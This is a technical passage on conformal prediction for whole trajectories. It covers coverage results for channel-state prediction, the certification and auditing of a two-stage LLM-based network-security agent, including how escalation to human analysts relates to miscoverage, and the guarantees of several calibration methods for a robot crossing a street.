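*TRACE-CRC* is useful for practice because it reports step and trajectory coverage side by side. It uses a neural network to predict channel state information, a table of numbers describing how a radio signal travels between transmitter and receiver. The network takes ten past tables as input and predicts the next 20. The paper counts a prediction as a failure if any of the 20 true tables lies outside its region, so "for all t" is inside the probability.

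The experiment used 1,000 independently simulated trajectories, 300 for calibration and 700 for testing, with a target coverage of 0.90. At that target, the maximum score needs at least nine calibration trajectories and the union bound at least 199, so 300 were enough for both. No controller acted on the predictions, and the experiment measured prediction misses, not safety violations.

| Method | Mean per-step coverage | Trajectory-level coverage | Average radius |
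|---|---|---|---|
| Each step calibrated separately | 0.872 | 0.710 | 10.73 |
| Adaptive rule for each step (AgACI) | 0.896 | 0.744 | 11.49 |
| Maximum score, equal weights | 0.973 | 0.882 | 19.52 |
| Maximum excess over a typical error profile | 0.965 | 0.903 | 14.30 |
| Union bound | 0.993 | 0.968 | 20.00 |
| The paper's own method | 0.978 | 0.933 | 13.64 |

AgACI combines several versions of ACI with different learning rates. Its average per-step coverage was within half a percentage point of the 0.90 target, but it missed at least one step in a quarter of the trajectories. Rules like this are designed only to reach the target on average across steps.

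The table also shows that misses cluster under separate calibration. Trajectories averaged 20 × 0.128 ≈ 2.6 misses, but only 29% had any, so those averaged about nine each. If misses at different steps had been independent, trajectory-level coverage would have been about 0.06 instead of 0.71.

#### Why the maximum score fell short

The maximum score should cover whole trajectories with probability 0.90, but its measured coverage was 0.882. The reported standard deviation of 0.005 does not establish a real failure, because it leaves out the largest source of variation, the choice of calibration set. *TRACE-CRC* calculated it from five runs of the randomised predictor, using the same 300 calibration and 700 test trajectories each time.

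With 300 calibration trajectories, the method selects the 271st smallest score. The method's true coverage then varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 0.017, and testing on 700 trajectories adds sampling error of 0.011. The combined standard deviation is about 0.021, so measured coverage of 0.882 or lower would occur in nearly one split out of five, even if the method worked as the theorem states.

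Other results from the same split also suggest that the 300 calibration trajectories were probably a little easier to predict than the 700 test trajectories. Separate calibration also missed its per-step target, covering 0.872 instead of 0.90. Three of the four adaptive versions of the trajectory-level score, which keep learning from test outcomes, covered between 0.891 and 0.898, slightly more than the plain maximum, and the fourth covered 0.919. Repeating the experiment with new random splits would settle the question, but the paper's 50 robustness runs only rearranged the 300 calibration trajectories among themselves.

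The radius is large because the steps are weighted equally. Allowing for the typical error at each step reduced the average radius from 19.52 to 14.30.

The paper's own method also adapts to the step and sorts trajectories into an easier and a harder group. It then picks a multiplier for the radii so that, with 90% confidence over the validation data, at most 10% of future trajectories contain a miss. Because this guarantee is calibration-conditional, the method should produce coverage somewhat above 0.90. The plain maximum score guarantees 0.90 only on average, so the comparison of 0.933 with 0.882 is uneven.

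### Security agents built from language models

An episode can also be a chain of decisions. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, examines an agent that first sorts network traffic into one of five categories and then names the attack variant. At each stage, conformal prediction turns the language model's probabilities into a set of possible labels. The trajectory fails if either set omits the correct label for its stage.

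Each stage has a failure probability of 0.05, so the union bound limits trajectory miscoverage to 0.10. Trajectory-level coverage averaged 0.927 across two data sets and six language models. One of the 12 combinations reached only 0.894, which is within ordinary variation. The calibration and test samples for each data set were all genuine attacks of a single category, so these figures do not measure how the agent treats harmless traffic.

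#### Miscoverage and escalation

Operators cannot measure trajectory miscoverage while an agent is running, because that requires the true labels. They can observe how often the agent escalates a case to a human analyst. A simple rule is to escalate whenever a prediction set does not contain exactly one label. Li warns against treating the escalation rate and the trajectory miscoverage rate as the same.

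Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases with these (invented) outcomes.

| Outcome | Cases | Miss | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label at each stage, both correct | 850 | no | no |
| Several labels at some stage, true labels included | 100 | no | yes |
| An empty set at some stage | 20 | yes | yes |
| One label at each stage, at least one wrong | 30 | yes | no |

The escalation rate is 12% and the miscoverage rate is 5%. The dangerous cases are the 30 in which the agent acts on a wrong label. They are a subset of the misses, so the coverage guarantee limits them, but the escalation rate does not.

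In the experiments, sets with more than one label were extremely rare. Most misses were empty sets, so escalation would have caught most misses, though Li did not measure the escalation rate.

Empty sets can also reveal a change in conditions. When Li calibrated the first stage on one data set and used it on the other, its sets never contained the true label in the 2,000 test cases for any of the 12 combinations. The best model's first choice was still right 78% of the time, but its probabilities were now too low to pass the calibrated threshold. Between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, which an operator could see without knowing any true labels.

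#### Auditing a chain that is already running

If the stages come from different suppliers, an operator may be unable to recalibrate them together, so Li proposes an audit instead. It checks both stages on labelled cases and puts a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the share of trajectories with a miss. With 397 audit cases from one data set and 109 from the other, the average bound was 0.124, higher than the 0.10 from the union bound. With 3,500 and 1,376 cases, the average fell to 0.086, although five of the 12 combinations still had bounds of about 0.10 or more. The calibration sets were also larger, but a larger audit lowers the bound even if the agent is no better.

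An audit can also show how far failures at the two stages overlap. For two stages, the probability of a miss is exactly

P(miss at stage 1) + P(miss at stage 2) − P(miss at both).

Li points out that, for three stages, subtracting all three pairwise overlaps from the sum of the failure probabilities gives a lower bound on the probability of at least one failure, which cannot support a safety claim. In one example, each stage fails half the time and each pair fails together 27% of the time. The formula gives 1.5 − 0.81 = 0.69, but the actual probability can be 0.73 or 0.96, depending on how often all three fail together. Subtracting any two of the overlaps instead gives a valid upper bound, which is 0.96 in this example.

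Measured overlap between the stages' failures can also come from the design of the task. In an earlier version of the study, the second label only renamed the first, so the two stages failed together and the average correlation between their failures was 0.78. With a separate second task, it fell to 0.30. A reviewer should check that the stages make different decisions before accepting a bound that relies on their overlap.

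### The street crossing, method by method

The table gives each method's result for 60 steps, 1,000 recordings and δ = 0.05. The results for robustness, the monitor and the final test require recordings of the complete robot. Probabilities are averages over calibration sets unless given with a confidence level. "No miss" implies "no violation" only if the planner obeys the tightened constraint at every step. Except in rows containing "whatever the pedestrians do", the results hold only if conditions match those in the recordings, apart from any stated shift.

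| Method | Result with 1,000 recordings | Strongest sentence it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Each step calibrated at δ | 951st smallest error at each step | At any one step named in advance, the pedestrian is inside her region with probability at least 95%. |
| Each step calibrated at δ/60 | No finite radius; it takes 1,199 recordings | None at 95%. With δ = 0.06, the next crossing has no miss with probability at least 94%. |
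| All steps pooled at δ | A finite radius | The expected share of steps with a miss in the next crossing is at most 5.1%. |
| Largest weighted error of each crossing | 951st smallest score | The next crossing has no miss with probability at least 95%. |
| The same, corrected for a bad calibration set | 966th smallest score | With 99% confidence, at least 95% of future crossings have no miss. |
| The same, corrected for a shift of 0.02 | 971st smallest score | The next crossing has no miss with probability at least 95%, if the total variation shift is at most 0.02. |
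| Robustness score of complete runs | 50th smallest score, positive if at most 49 runs scored zero or less | The next crossing reaches at least this robustness score with probability at least 95%. |
| Direct runtime monitor | 951st smallest overestimate of robustness | At one step named in advance, the monitor clears a crossing that ends in a violation with probability at most 5%. |
| ACI, level carried over | The guarantee needs no recordings | In the first 1,000 crossings, at most 3,006 of the 60,000 steps have a miss, whatever the pedestrians do. |
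| ACI widened by CAFHT, settings fixed in advance | 951st smallest score | The next crossing has no miss with probability at least 95%, and at most eight misses whatever the pedestrians do. |
| Test of the finished robot without a violation | Upper bound of 0.3% | With 95% confidence, the robot violates its requirement in at most 0.3% of such crossings. |
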